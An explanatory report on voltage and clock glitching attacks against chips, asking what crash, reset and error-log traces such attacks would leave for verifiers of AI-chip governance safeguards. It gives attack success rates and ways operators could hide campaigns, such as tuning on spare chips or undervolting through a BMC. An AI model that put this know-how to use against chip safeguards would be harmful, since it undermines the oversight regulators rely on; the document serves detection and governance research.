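# Crash, reset and brownout traces of fault-injection attacks on AI chips

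## What are glitching attacks, and who would read a chip's logs for signs of them?

A fault-injection attack disturbs a chip's operating conditions to cause computing errors that the attacker can use. Attackers can do this with lasers, electromagnetic pulses or heat, but the cheapest methods disturb the supply voltage or the clock. Engineers call a brief, timed disturbance of either one a glitch. *SoK*, an introductory survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), lists a smart meter, a SpaceX Starlink terminal and the Nintendo Switch among the devices hacked with glitches, and prices glitching equipment at roughly 50 to 600 US dollars.

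Glitching matters for AI chips because several research groups have proposed adding safeguards to them, such as usage limits, location checks and reports on what the chip has been computing. The company or government that runs the chips may want to defeat those safeguards and has physical access to the hardware, so glitching is an obvious method to try. Most attempts fail, and many of the failures crash the chip or force it to restart. Crashes and restarts can leave records that an outside party might be able to read.

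### Why too little voltage makes a circuit err

A digital chip works in steps, and a clock signal sets the pace. At each tick, or clock edge, small storage elements called flip-flops take in whatever value stands at their inputs. Between ticks the signals travel from one row of flip-flops, through logic gates, to the next row. They have to get there before the next edge. Liu and colleagues write the condition as

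T_clk > D_clk2q + D_pMax + T_setup − T_skew

T_clk is the length of one clock cycle. D_clk2q is the time a flip-flop needs to output its new value after a clock edge, D_pMax is the delay along the slowest path through the gates, and T_setup is how long an input must hold steady before the next edge. T_skew corrects for the clock reaching the two flip-flops at slightly different times. If the right-hand side exceeds the left, the receiving flip-flop stores a value that has not finished arriving. It may also hover briefly between 0 and 1 before settling on either one, which is called metastability.

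An attacker can violate the inequality by shortening a clock cycle, which reduces T_clk, or by lowering the voltage, which increases D_pMax. At a lower voltage, each transistor takes longer to switch the gate after it.

In an invented example, a chip runs at 1 GHz, so each clock cycle lasts 1,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Its flip-flops take 50 picoseconds to put out a value and 50 to take one in, the slowest path takes 800, and the skew is zero. The total is 900, which leaves 100 picoseconds to spare. The chip normally runs at 0.9 volts, and its transistors begin to conduct at 0.3. If the flip-flops' own delays stay fixed, for simplicity, the standard delay formula that Liu and colleagues reproduce gives the following figures.

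| Supply voltage | Slowest path | Total time needed | Paths that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 V | 800 ps | 900 ps | none |
| 0.85 V | 897 ps | 997 ps | none, with 3 ps to spare |
| 0.80 V | 1,020 ps | 1,120 ps | those that normally take over 706 ps |
| 0.70 V | 1,391 ps | 1,491 ps | those that normally take over 518 ps |

A clock glitch causes the same faults without changing the voltage. If a single cycle lasts 850 picoseconds instead of 1,000, every path that normally takes more than 750 picoseconds fails in that cycle, while the cycles before and after it run correctly. Liu and colleagues treat voltage and clock glitches as "functionally the same" because later experiments found that the two produced identical faults.

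### From a wrong bit to a crash

An attempt is one injected disturbance and its outcome. Suppose an attacker wants a chip to run altered firmware and injects a disturbance while the chip is checking the firmware's digital signature. The disturbance may have no effect, in which case the chip rejects the firmware. It may cause an unusable fault, where a value comes out wrong but the check still fails, or the error lands in data the chip doesn't use afterwards. It may cause a crash or reset, for instance by corrupting the address of the next instruction, so that the processor executes meaningless bytes until a timer restarts it. Or it may cause the fault the attacker wanted, such as a skipped jump to the "reject" branch, after which the altered firmware runs.

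The table shows why this last outcome is hard to produce. At 0.85 volts the invented chip works perfectly. At 0.80 its slowest paths fail, and at 0.70 so many fail that the processor would probably be unable to keep running. Yuce, Schaumont and Witteman (2018), in *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software*, call the level of stress at which errors begin the fault sensitivity, and say the number of wrong bits grows gradually above it. A useful fault needs a few wrong bits in the right place while the rest of the processor works well enough to execute what comes next, which leaves only a narrow range of stress just above the fault sensitivity.

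The attacker must choose the right strength for the disturbance and time it to coincide with the targeted instruction. A change in supply voltage reaches the whole chip, so the attacker cannot aim it at one circuit. Yuce and colleagues note that adjusting the strength alone does not determine which part of the processor produces an error.

A campaign, meaning the whole series of attempts against one chip, is therefore largely a search. Success rates vary widely between targets and can rise steeply once the search is over. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites precisely timed clock glitches that worked every time on a chip the experimenters had already studied. So failures will tend to cluster early in a campaign.

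### A glitch at boot and a long spell of low voltage

Many modern chips contain a security processor, a small core that starts before the rest of the chip, checks the firmware and holds the chip's secret keys. Its first instructions come from the boot ROM, code that the manufacturer fixes permanently in the silicon. The firmware check is an attractive target for a glitch because it happens at nearly the same moment in every start, and one wrong result can give the attacker's firmware control of everything that runs afterwards. If a glitch fails, the attacker can restart the chip and try again.

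In sustained undervolting, the attacker holds the supply voltage for seconds or hours below the level the chip needs at its current speed, while the processor runs ordinary software. Yuce and colleagues call this underfeeding and rate its precision in time as low, because the reduced voltage affects every clock cycle. The attacker can't choose when errors occur and has to wait for them to appear in a computation worth corrupting. On some processors the attacker doesn't need to touch the board, because software can change the operating conditions of the chip it runs on.

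The two methods should leave different traces. A failed glitch at boot ends early, when little besides the boot code is running and few error-reporting programs have started. Undervolting disturbs a system that is already running, with its error registers, drivers and logs all working.

### Resets, error registers and signed reports

What survives a failure depends first on the kind of reset. A cold reset turns the power off and on again, so ordinary memory and registers lose their contents. A warm reset restarts the chip with the power still on, and some registers keep their values, often including one that gives the reason for the reset. To survive a cold reset, a count of resets must be stored in non-volatile storage, such as flash memory or fuses.

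A brownout is a drop in supply voltage below a set threshold. Many chips have a detector that resets the chip when this happens and holds it in reset until the voltage recovers, because a processor running at low voltage may corrupt its data. Brownouts can also occur without an attack, for example because of a failing power supply or a sudden jump in load.

A machine-check error is a hardware error that a processor detects in itself, typically through redundant check bits stored alongside data, and reports through dedicated registers. The hardware can correct some of these errors and keep running, but an uncorrectable one often crashes the machine. On NVIDIA's AI chips, the driver reports many hardware and software faults as Xid errors, which are numbered messages in the host computer's log.

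The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a separate computer on the server board that controls power and keeps its own event log. It runs even when the main processors are off, so it can record a failure that the crashed chip could not. However, whoever runs the server also administers the BMC and can usually clear or edit its log.

Remote attestation is meant to get around that kind of interference. A distant party sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip combines it with measurements of its own state, usually cryptographic fingerprints of the firmware it has loaded, signs the result with a key held in the chip and sends it back as an attestation report. A valid signature ties the report to a genuine chip, and the random number rules out an old report sent again. The guarantee extends only to what the report covers, so an event log is an attested log only if the report covers its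 content. Anyone reading a log outside the report has to trust whoever passed it on. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker has neither extracted the key nor taken over the code that fills in the report, and a successful glitch at boot might achieve either.

### The operator and the verifier

A glitch might attack several kinds of safeguard. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, describes chips that report how much computation a training run used, chips that give evidence of their location, and chips that work only with a current licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a version of licensing from the research organisation RAND, in which a chip with an expired licence drops to 1 percent of its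 performance. To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a cryptographic challenge. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a quick answer means that the chip is near the server.

Chip security ordinarily protects the user from outsiders, but in all of these cases the users may be the attackers, as O'Gara and colleagues point out. The operator, who houses and runs the chips, controls the power supply, the board, the cooling and the network cable. The verifier, who wants to know whether the safeguards are intact, may be a regulator or a treaty partner on another continent, and can rely only on the signed reports and an occasional visit.

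Manufacturers can make chips harder to glitch, but the record is not encouraging. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) cites several cases in which individual researchers on low budgets bypassed the hardware security of leading companies, and adds that hardware-level flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, found that commercial chips already have much of the necessary technology, but that its designers typically did not plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip.

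If a chip relies on a single licence check, an attacker has to defeat only that check, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of separate security blocks across the chip. Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave enough room for glitch detectors and other protections, and thinks a well-resourced non-state group could mount voltage-glitch attacks on licence checks.

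### Detecting what nobody can prevent

Since prevention may fail, several of these authors settle for detection. The usual term is tamper-evident, which O'Gara and colleagues define as measures that let an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply but do not stop it. CNAS argued in January 2024 that tamper-evident chips could be secure enough wherever occasional physical inspections are possible. It estimated that adequate hardware security would take 18 months to four years of work. Baker and colleagues treat tamper evidence as the minimum, because a verifier can rely on a chip's firmware checks only if the operator cannot secretly disable them. Unless the chip is also tamper-proof, they add, someone must inspect chips at random. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the aim is that a state that attacks its own chips leaves evidence others can find later.

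Others want the hardware to react as well. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early proposal for programmable compliance hardware, would have the device detect physical tampering and disable the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes tamper-proof chips as, in effect, tamper-evident chips with built-in enforcement, and estimates that they are one to five years away. False alarms do more harm when the response is automatic, though. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a small rate of false alerts per chip could disrupt training on a cluster of thousands.

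How useful detection is depends on the attacker. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial operators. Covert operators will spend heavily to defeat a safeguard but don't want to be caught, so evidence of tampering deters them. It does little to deter openly adversarial operators, who no longer care about being caught, and it can arrive after the forbidden computation has finished.

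These proposals rely mostly on physical evidence, such as a broken seal, a breached enclosure or a scarred package. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the established methods depend on special packaging that nobody can remove without visible damage, and that there is little evidence of how well tamper-proofing works in practice. A voltage glitch may leave no such damage, because it acts through the power supply and the attacker need not open the chip's package. Undervolting by software leaves nothing for an inspector to see. An enclosure around the whole board would help against glitching with hardware. Without one, or if the attack is done in software, the evidence will probably come from the traces of failed attempts.

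Even a perfect record of an attack would need somebody to act on it, and most plans still fall back on physical inspection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for policing an international AI agreement. Seven use on-site inspectors, six use challenge inspections, and four use verification features on the chips themselves. Inspectors are expensive, and people can fool them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly set up non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to replace machines already shipped illegally to China. An inspector who only reads serial numbers would also pass a glitched chip, because its number is genuine.

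Avellar and Grunewald would therefore run remote location checks continuously and request video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a security standard for AI developers, includes a control from the US standards institute NIST under which an organisation inspects for tampering at random, at fixed intervals or upon indications of need. NIST's examples of such indications include changed packaging and a new factory location. An odd run of resets in an attested log could also prompt an inspection, even if it proved nothing by itself. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses, starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation and more intrusive checks, with temporary shutdowns and partial penalties only near the end.

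## How many resets does an attack on a security processor cause?

Resets reveal an attack only if it causes enough of them to stand out. The best published counts come from attacks on AMD's Epyc server chips. Each chip contains a security processor that runs Secure Encrypted Virtualization, a feature that encrypts the memory of a customer's virtual machine so that the hosting company cannot read it. In 2021, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin glitched the security processors of three generations of Epyc chips and recorded how often they succeeded.

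### Three AMD server chips

Early in each start, the boot ROM loads a public key from flash memory on the board and checks that the key is AMD's. The processor then uses the key to check the firmware it loads next. The Berlin team replaced AMD's key with its own and tried to make the processor accept it. If the processor did, it ran the team's code. Otherwise, it stopped loading firmware, and the team's equipment reset the chip and tried again.

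Each attempt took 3.14 seconds, which allows a little over 1,100 attempts an hour. The glitch took almost none of that time. The board limited the rate because it could not be reset again until about three seconds after the previous reset.

| Chip | All attempts | Attempts with the final settings | Attempts per success, final settings | Time for that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epyc 72F3 (Zen 3) | 170 successes in 486,695 (0.035%) | 6 in 4,653 (0.129%) | 775 | 41 min |
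| Epyc 7272 (Zen 2) | 17 in 15,459 (0.110%) | 6 in 3,467 (0.173%) | 578 | 30 min |
| Epyc 7281 (Zen 1) | 144 in 110,382 (0.130%) | 36 in 18,309 (0.197%) | 509 | 27 min |

An attacker needs far fewer attempts than the largest number in the table, 486,695. That many attempts take almost 18 days at 3.14 seconds each, but the team was studying the chip and continued long after its first success. On every chip, the first success came in under six hours, or within about 6,900 attempts, after roughly half an hour of manual preparation. The team then stayed close to the settings that had worked, and the success rate rose to between 0.13 and 0.20 percent.

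Every failed attempt produced a reset, but not necessarily a crash. From outside, the team could see only whether the processor went on loading firmware. If it stopped, either it had correctly rejected the false key or the glitch had crashed it, and the published counts don't distinguish between the two. In a log, such a campaign would therefore probably appear as a run of resets triggered from outside the chip, and a log that recorded only crashes might miss much of it.

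The team also reported average waits of 13.5 minutes for the Zen 1 chip and 46.5 minutes for the Zen 3 chip, but its own success rates imply 27 and 41 minutes. The reported waits correspond to about 260 and 890 resets, and the success rates to 509 and 775. The team warned that its successes were not spread evenly over time, which may explain some of the gap. The final rate for the Zen 3 chip is also uncertain because it is based on only six successes in 4,653 attempts. Even if the attempts were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 350 to 2,100 attempts per success. The average can therefore be estimated only roughly, at several hundred resets.

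### Lucky and unlucky campaigns

Individual campaigns can differ greatly from the average. Suppose that every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before it. The chance that all of the first n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The mean number of attempts up to and including the first success is 1/p. To find how many attempts it takes before a given share q of campaigns has succeeded, set P(n) equal to q and solve for n:

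n = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

With the final Zen 3 rate, p = 0.00129, the mean is about 775 attempts and the spread is as follows.

| Share of campaigns that have succeeded | Attempts | Time at 3.14 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 2 minutes |
| 25% | 223 | 12 minutes |
| 50% | 537 | 28 minutes |
| 75% | 1,074 | 56 minutes |
| 95% | 2,321 | 2 hours |
| 99% | 3,568 | 3 hours 7 minutes |

The median, 537, is well below the mean because a few very long campaigns raise the mean. One campaign in twenty ends within 40 attempts, so an alarm that triggers only after 100 resets would be too late to catch it.

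Under this model, the attacker should expect to need another 775 attempts no matter how many have already failed. Spreading the attempts over several chips doesn't change the chance of success either, provided that the same settings work on all of them and the attacker doesn't mind which chip the attack succeeds on. Forty attempts on each of 20 chips have a 64 percent chance of at least one success, the same as 800 attempts on a single chip, though the attacker would have to prepare 20 boards.

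Since the real successes came unevenly, the model cannot be quite right. As an invented example, suppose that the Zen 3 chip succeeds at a rate of 0.24 percent on half of all days and 0.018 percent on the other half, perhaps because of temperature. The average is still 0.129 percent, and the share of campaigns that succeed within 40 attempts barely falls, from 5.0 to 4.9 percent. But after 2,321 attempts, a third of all campaigns have still not succeeded, compared with one in twenty under the simple model. Uneven success rates therefore produce many more long campaigns while leaving almost as many short ones. This is a mixed result for a verifier, because the long campaigns were already the easy ones to notice.

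### Two glitches in one start

Microsoft's Xbox One, launched in 2013, also starts from a security processor inside an AMD chip. Microsoft expected the console's owners to attack it. *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of a talk by security researcher Markus Gaasedelen at the RE//verse conference, describes a boot ROM with randomized stalls, layers of redundant checks and code meant to withstand several targeted glitches. Nobody publicly broke it for about twelve years.

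Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One with two voltage glitches during the same startup. The first made the processor skip the step that switches on memory protection. The second corrupted a copying operation, which made the processor run code that Gaasedelen had supplied. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One*, a trade publication's account of the talk, puts the success rate of each glitch on the order of 1 percent and of the pair at about 1 in 10,000. These round figures are much less exact than the Berlin team's counts.

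The second glitch greatly raises the number of resets, because each reset switches the memory protection back on and both glitches therefore have to work in the same start. Each glitch works about once in 100 attempts, so getting both takes an average of 10,000 attempts. If Gaasedelen could have kept the result of the first glitch and worked on the second separately, the two would have taken about 200 attempts in total. By the formula above, half of all campaigns would need more than about 6,900 attempts, and one in twenty would finish within about 510.

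Randomized stalls increase the count in a similar way. If a hypothetical boot ROM pauses for one of 50 equally likely lengths of time before a sensitive check, a glitch timed for one of those lengths coincides with the check in one start out of 50 on average. These countermeasures did not stop the attack on the Xbox One, but they probably made it cause many more resets, which would make it easier to detect from reset counts.

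All of this applies to a glitch whose settings are already good, and finding those settings took far longer. Semiconductor Engineering puts the campaigns at roughly 100,000 to millions of reboots and says that finding reliable settings took millions of tuning runs. Gaasedelen also could not see what the processor was doing, and Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) quotes a report that the attack required new tools for observing the hardware. If the final attack takes 10,000 attempts and the tuning takes a million or more, at least 99 percent of the resets happen during tuning.

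### NVIDIA's Tegra X2

NVIDIA makes most of the chips that AI governance proposals focus on, and a similar attack has worked on one of its older products. The Tegra X2, introduced in 2016, combines ordinary processor cores and a graphics processor on one chip. Tesla used it for driver assistance and Mercedes-Benz used it in its infotainment system. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) describes a glitching attack on the chip's security processor. The attack re-enabled a hidden loader that NVIDIA uses for testing and disables in the chips it sells. The loader accepts unsigned code, so re-enabling it gave the attackers full control of the chip's startup.

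The experimenters reported how long the attack took rather than how many attempts it needed. The first two successes came about eight hours into the search. The experimenters then restricted the search to glitch timings close to the two that had worked. After that, the glitch worked reliably in under ten seconds, and usually in under two.

Their planning gives a rough upper limit on the number of attempts. They calculated that one sweep over all of the about 221,000 candidate moments would take a little over eight minutes. At that pace, eight hours would allow some 13 million attempts, each beginning with a reset of the whole system. The real number must have been lower, possibly by a large factor, because they assumed that the result of a glitch can be read at once and left out all other delays. By the same reasoning, two seconds would allow fewer than a thousand attempts. The limit for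 an average attack on the AMD chips, which took about half an hour, would be no higher.

*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* points out that the number of tries per second can matter more to an attacker than the success rate. A glitch that rarely works is good enough if the attacker can repeat it hundreds of times a second. Speed makes no difference to a verifier who counts resets, provided that something counts them all, because a fast campaign causes as many resets as a slow one with the same success rate.

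After the experimenters disclosed the attack, NVIDIA reproduced it, confirmed that the Tegra X2 and earlier chips were vulnerable, and said that all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. The experimenters found some support for this in leaked boot code for a revised Tegra X1, which contained most of the standard software protections that the X2 lacked. The two-second figure therefore describes an unprotected chip from the last decade. NVIDIA's current data-center chips may need many more attempts, but these experiments can't be used to estimate how many.

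### Faster searches on microcontrollers

The Berlin team chose its settings at random within limits, and the Tegra experimenters swept through theirs. Both methods use little of the information from failed attempts. A program that used this information to choose its next settings should fail less often, which would shorten the part of the campaign that causes most of the resets.

In *GlitchLab*, Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) tested two such programs at Keysight Technologies, a maker of test equipment. They used three laboratory boards of the same model, each with a simple microcontroller, a small processor of the kind found in appliances. At a given voltage, outcomes tend to run in order from no effect through useful faults to crashes, and the program RL-Q uses this order to close in on the boundary. The other program, SOBAS, does not assume this order and trains a statistical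 model on the outcomes so far.

RL-Q and SOBAS each ran ten campaigns against each of three targets, with at most 5,000 attempts per campaign, and every campaign found a useful fault. RL-Q needed a median of 25 attempts to corrupt an encryption in a way that helps reveal its key, 50 to make a loop end early and 698 to make a password check accept a wrong password. The medians for SOBAS were 52, 94 and 3,188. Two standard optimization methods never got past the password check within 5,000 attempts.

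After the first success, the ranking changed. SOBAS produced the wanted fault in 60 percent of its attempts on the encryption, 28 percent on the loop and 3.4 percent on the password check, compared with 6.4, 3.9 and 0.16 percent for RL-Q. SOBAS also avoids settings that it predicts will crash the board, because crashes slow the attack. Avoiding crashes would also help an attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed.

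The medians leave out the work of narrowing the range of possible moments for the glitch. Both programs started with a range 10 to 100 times smaller than the full one, while the standard methods had to search the full range. Hossain and colleagues state that the results therefore compare whole campaigns and not only search methods. When they started RL-Q from the full range on the encryption, the first useful fault came after roughly 600 attempts, against a median of 25 with the narrow range.

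An attacker can narrow the range without causing resets, for example by measuring the chip's power consumption during normal operation. In two tests on the encryption, the language model Grok 4.6 ranked the likely moments from power measurements, and the search then hit a useful fault after 18 and 84 attempts, compared with 129 and 205 for a simpler ranking by signal strength.

It would be a mistake to apply these numbers to a server chip. The microcontroller ran a single short program with no operating system, and the program sent back a reply, so the search could distinguish a wrong answer, a garbled answer and silence. The Berlin team could tell only whether the AMD processor had continued. One test by Hossain and colleagues suggests how much this matters. With its full set of outcomes, RL-Q got past the password check on attempt 115. With feedback reduced to success or failure, it had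 no success in 1,500 attempts. The same change made little difference on the encryption, and each comparison was a single run, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But of the three targets, accepting a wrong password is the most similar to accepting the wrong firmware.

The boards also had none of the Xbox One's protections, and they all used the same chip model and equipment. Hossain and colleagues do not claim that their results extend to other chips or to commercial firmware. Still, the Berlin team needed at most about 6,900 attempts for a first success with a largely random search, and a better search would probably take fewer, even with poor feedback, so a verifier should not treat the 2021 counts as a minimum.

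### Tuning on one chip and attacking another

The verifier sees only the resets of the chip that sends the reports. Tuning the attack causes most of the resets in every case with enough published data to tell, and an attacker can often do the tuning on a different chip. An operator with thousands of identical chips can use a few for tuning and report them as broken, or buy some that no verifier has registered.

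| Target | Attempts spent on tuning | Attempts per success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AMD server chips | up to about 6,900 before the first success | about 510 to 775 |
| Xbox One | about 100,000 to millions | about 10,000 |
| Tegra X2 | eight hours, at most 13 million | usually under two seconds, fewer than 1,000 |
| Microcontroller boards | medians of 25 to 3,188, with the moment roughly known | 2 to 29 with SOBAS |

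The left-hand column is incomplete. On the Tegra X2, for example, the experimenters spent another eight hours tuning with their own test program before they attacked the real target. Many of those tuning attempts may have caused no reset, since the chip had already started and needed a restart only if it crashed. The microcontroller boards also needed a reset only after a faulty or failed response. Attacks on a chip during startup, however, required a new start for each attempt.

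The amount of tuning an attacker can move to a spare chip depends on how similar two chips of the same model are. Small manufacturing differences change the voltage at which a chip begins to make errors, and differences between boards change the shape of the disturbance that reaches it. The Berlin team determined settings separately for each of its three chips, but each chip was from a different generation. Hossain and colleagues used three boards of one model but started every search from scratch, so their results show that the search works on each board but don't establish whether settings found on one board work on another. Most likely, a spare chip gives the attacker good initial settings that still need some adjustment on the monitored chip. In that case, the monitored chip's log would show at least the figures in the right-hand column and perhaps a few hundred more attempts.

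The number of times an attacker must succeed depends on the purpose. Glitching the boot ROM bypasses its check only until the next restart. To keep altered firmware running, the attacker has to glitch the chip again at every start, and can leave a small device inside the server to do so. This would add a few seconds to each start on the Tegra X2. On the AMD chips it would add several hundred resets on average, so an ordinary maintenance restart would look very strange in any log that counted resets.

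An attacker who wants the chip's secret keys to forge its reports needs to succeed only once. The Berlin team obtained such keys from the AMD chips. If the operator extracts the keys before the chip enters monitored service, all the resets happen before the verifier starts reading the log. A log that begins with the chip's first report would miss these resets, but a counter that starts at the factory and that nobody can set back would still include them.

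## What errors appear when a running processor is undervolted or overclocked?

An attack on a running processor does not require a restart for every attempt, as a glitch at boot does. The attacker can lower the voltage until a result comes out wrong and then raise it again, and if the attack goes well, the machine keeps running throughout. Researchers have done this to desktop computers and servers, and have attacked a phone in a similar way by speeding up its clock. Their experiments show which failures such an attack causes and which of them the machine detects.

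Most of the experiments targeted Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). SGX runs a program in an enclave, a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read or change, and lets the enclave prove to a remote party what code it is running. Many cloud customers rely on it to keep out the company that hosts the machine. An enclave is a reasonable comparison for a safeguard on an AI chip because in both cases whoever controls the hardware may be the attacker.

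### The order of errors as the voltage falls

Kenjar, Frassetto and colleagues (2019), in *V0LTpwn*, undervolted three Intel desktop processors through a software control that exists mainly for people who like to tune their computers. They repeated a calculation whose correct answer they knew, looked for wrong answers, and watched the processor's error registers. The failures appeared in this order:

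| Supply voltage | What happens | What the machine notices |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly too low | The hardware corrects its own errors and the results are right | Corrected machine-check errors |
| Just above the point of instability | Some results contain wrong bits | Nothing about the wrong results |
| Lower still | Programs and the operating system fail | Exceptions, then a freeze or crash |

An exception is a signal that interrupts a program when the processor cannot continue normally. A machine-check exception reports a hardware error that the processor could not correct.

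Attackers aim for the conditions in the middle row, which Kenjar and colleagues found about 5 millivolts above the voltage at which the system became unstable. The voltage on these machines changes in 5-millivolt steps, so the attacker works one step away from a crash.

The wrong results are silent because of where they arise. Machine-check circuits detect errors in places such as caches and buses, largely using check bits. Kenjar and colleagues concluded that their wrong bits came from the core itself, not the caches. If a core computes a wrong value and then stores it, the check bits will probably match that value, and a later check will not detect the error.

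Some instructions fail sooner than others. In *Plundervolt*, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues could corrupt multiplications on Intel processors but not additions or shifts. They suspect this is because signals travel further in a multiplier, which fits the timing condition for flip-flops. But that can't be the full explanation, because Kenjar and colleagues got wrong bits from simple logical operations on long vectors.

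Test programs occasionally crashed with an invalid-instruction exception, although they contained no invalid instructions. The error registers showed corrected errors in the circuits that decode instructions. Such a crash is therefore another possible trace of undervolting, but it is weak evidence because software bugs can cause the same exception.

The order also depends on the clock speed. At low speeds, Kenjar and colleagues saw almost only corrected errors. At high speeds, the machine was more likely to crash outright than to raise a machine-check exception. This makes a verifier's job harder, because AI chips spend most of their time under heavy load, and a machine that crashes outright may not record why.

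On these machines the lowered voltage setting survived a warm reset, so a computer that crashed from undervolting might restart at the same voltage and crash again.

### Differences between cores, chips and temperatures

Kenjar and colleagues wrote a small enclave program that should always take the same branch. With the best settings, three cores of one processor took the wrong branch in 99, 96 and 99 percent of runs, while the fourth showed hardly any faults. They then attacked an enclave that used OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, to check a message's authentication code. On a newer six-core processor, one core produced the intended error in about 96 percent of attempts on average, while the rates for the other five ranged from 0 to 27 percent.

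Each core also had its own pattern of errors. On one core of the six-core chip, 999 of 1,000 faults changed a single bit, and on another 998 of 1,000 changed at least three. For a given core, the affected bit positions within a word stayed the same over time and at different clock speeds. All cores on these chips share one supply voltage, but they begin to fail at voltages 5 to 10 millivolts apart. A voltage that causes silent errors on one core may therefore crash another, which can bring down the whole machine.

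The fewer times the target repeats its calculation, the further the attacker must lower the voltage to cause an error. Murdock and colleagues measured this on a low-power Intel processor by repeating one multiplication. The table shows how far they had to lower the voltage below the level at which a billion repetitions produced a wrong result.

| Repetitions | Further drop before a wrong result |
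|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0 mV |
| 100 million | 1 mV |
| 10 million | 2 mV |
| 1 million | 11 mV |
| 500,000 | 16 mV |
| 100,000 | none seen before a crash at 31 mV |

The first three rows mean little individually because their voltages differ by less than 5 millivolts, which seems to be the regulator's step size. Over the whole range, lowering the voltage by 16 millivolts made errors about 2,000 times as frequent, but even at the lowest voltage only about one multiplication in 500,000 went wrong. An attacker can therefore cause an error at a fairly safe voltage if the program repeats the same step for seconds, but must go much closer to a crash to disrupt a step that happens once, such as a licence check.

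Chips of the same model also differ in how much undervolting they tolerate. Murdock and colleagues tested three copies of one processor, and one could be undervolted about 90 millivolts further than the other two before it crashed. Its normal voltage was also higher, perhaps because the factory set each chip's voltage individually after testing.

The undervolting needed to cause errors also depends on temperature. One chip reliably made errors at 47 °C, but at 39 °C it needed another 20 millivolts of undervolting to make the same ones. That is four times the 5-millivolt margin in *V0LTpwn*. An attacker who found the right voltage on a cool chip and used it on a hot one could easily cause a crash.

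Because of these differences, an attacker can probably move most of the crashes to a spare chip but not the whole search, as with glitching. Kenjar and colleagues recommend searching for the voltage on a second processor of the same model, because the search will probably crash the machine several times and someone might notice. They say the usable range is very similar within a model, which seems hard to reconcile with the 90-millivolt difference in *Plundervolt*. Part of that difference may come from the factory setting, which an attacker can read and allow for. But Kenjar and colleagues still tested each core of the target machine before attacking it, because every core behaved differently.

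### Intel's fix and two ways around it

Murdock and colleagues reported their attack to Intel in June 2019. Intel then updated the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, to switch off software control of the voltage. It also updated the processor's internal code so that SGX's attestation includes whether that control is on. If it is, the remote party checking the attestation receives a notice that the machine needs to be reconfigured.

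The second part is close to what a verifier of AI chips would want, a signed statement about undervolting that the machine's owner cannot simply edit. But it describes only a setting, and doesn't record whether anybody has lowered the voltage or how often the machine has crashed. The first part also reached users unevenly. *VoltPillager* (Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2020) reports that two of three test computers still allowed undervolting by software with the latest BIOS installed.

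Intel's changes don't stop someone who controls the voltage regulator, a separate chip on the motherboard. Chen and colleagues built a device for about 30 dollars that sends its own commands to the regulator. They used it to recover secret keys from enclaves and, on one of the computers, to corrupt an enclave's signatures while software voltage control was switched off. Intel replied that SGX is not meant to withstand attacks that involve opening the case. That exclusion removes much of the protection for AI chips whose operator may be hostile.

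Chen and colleagues found that two desktop processors crashed at about 20 millivolts below the voltage that produced the first wrong result. At lower clock speeds, the processors crashed before producing any wrong result. Kenjar and colleagues had seen only corrected errors at low speeds, probably because the software control stopped them from lowering the voltage enough to cause anything worse.

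Direct control of the regulator also makes the attack much quicker. Chen and colleagues got a wrong multiplication within 1,680 repetitions, while Murdock and colleagues saw none in 100,000. With fixed settings, 53 of 60 runs produced a fault.

The shortest voltage dips lasted about 20 microseconds. The processor's voltage readings refresh roughly a thousand times a second, which Chen and colleagues consider too slow to catch short glitches. If each reading captures a single instant, readings would catch about 2 percent of 20-microsecond dips. In one failure unrelated to low voltage, the processor froze when the device's commands repeatedly collided with the processor's own.

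In *PMFault*, Chen and Oswald (2023) attacked a server without opening it. On a widely used Supermicro board, the BMC has its own connection to the voltage regulator. Someone with full administrator rights on the server could exploit weaknesses in the BMC to undervolt the main processor, an Intel Xeon. SGX attestation does not cover the BMC's firmware, so Intel's fix doesn't address this attack. The BMC also keeps the server's event log, so an attacker who breaks into it might control both the voltage and the log. Supermicro's next generation of boards blocks the attack.

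In *PMFault*, a Xeon server processor made the same kinds of errors as the desktop chips once its voltage fell. *Plundervolt* had tested a different Xeon, the E5-1630 v4, but the software control had no effect on its voltage. That earlier result therefore shows that one software method failed on one chip, not that server processors are immune.

Chen and Oswald destroyed a Xeon processor within seconds by raising its voltage far above the specified maximum, then repeated this with a second one. On a server board from another manufacturer, ASRock, they cut the processor's power supply. Restarting the server remotely then left it in an endless loop, and an administrator would have had to disconnect the power by hand. Neither result helps an attacker who wants a chip's keys, but such an attacker might destroy a chip by accident. A remote verifier would then stop receiving reports from the chip,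 as it would after an ordinary hardware failure.

### A faster clock

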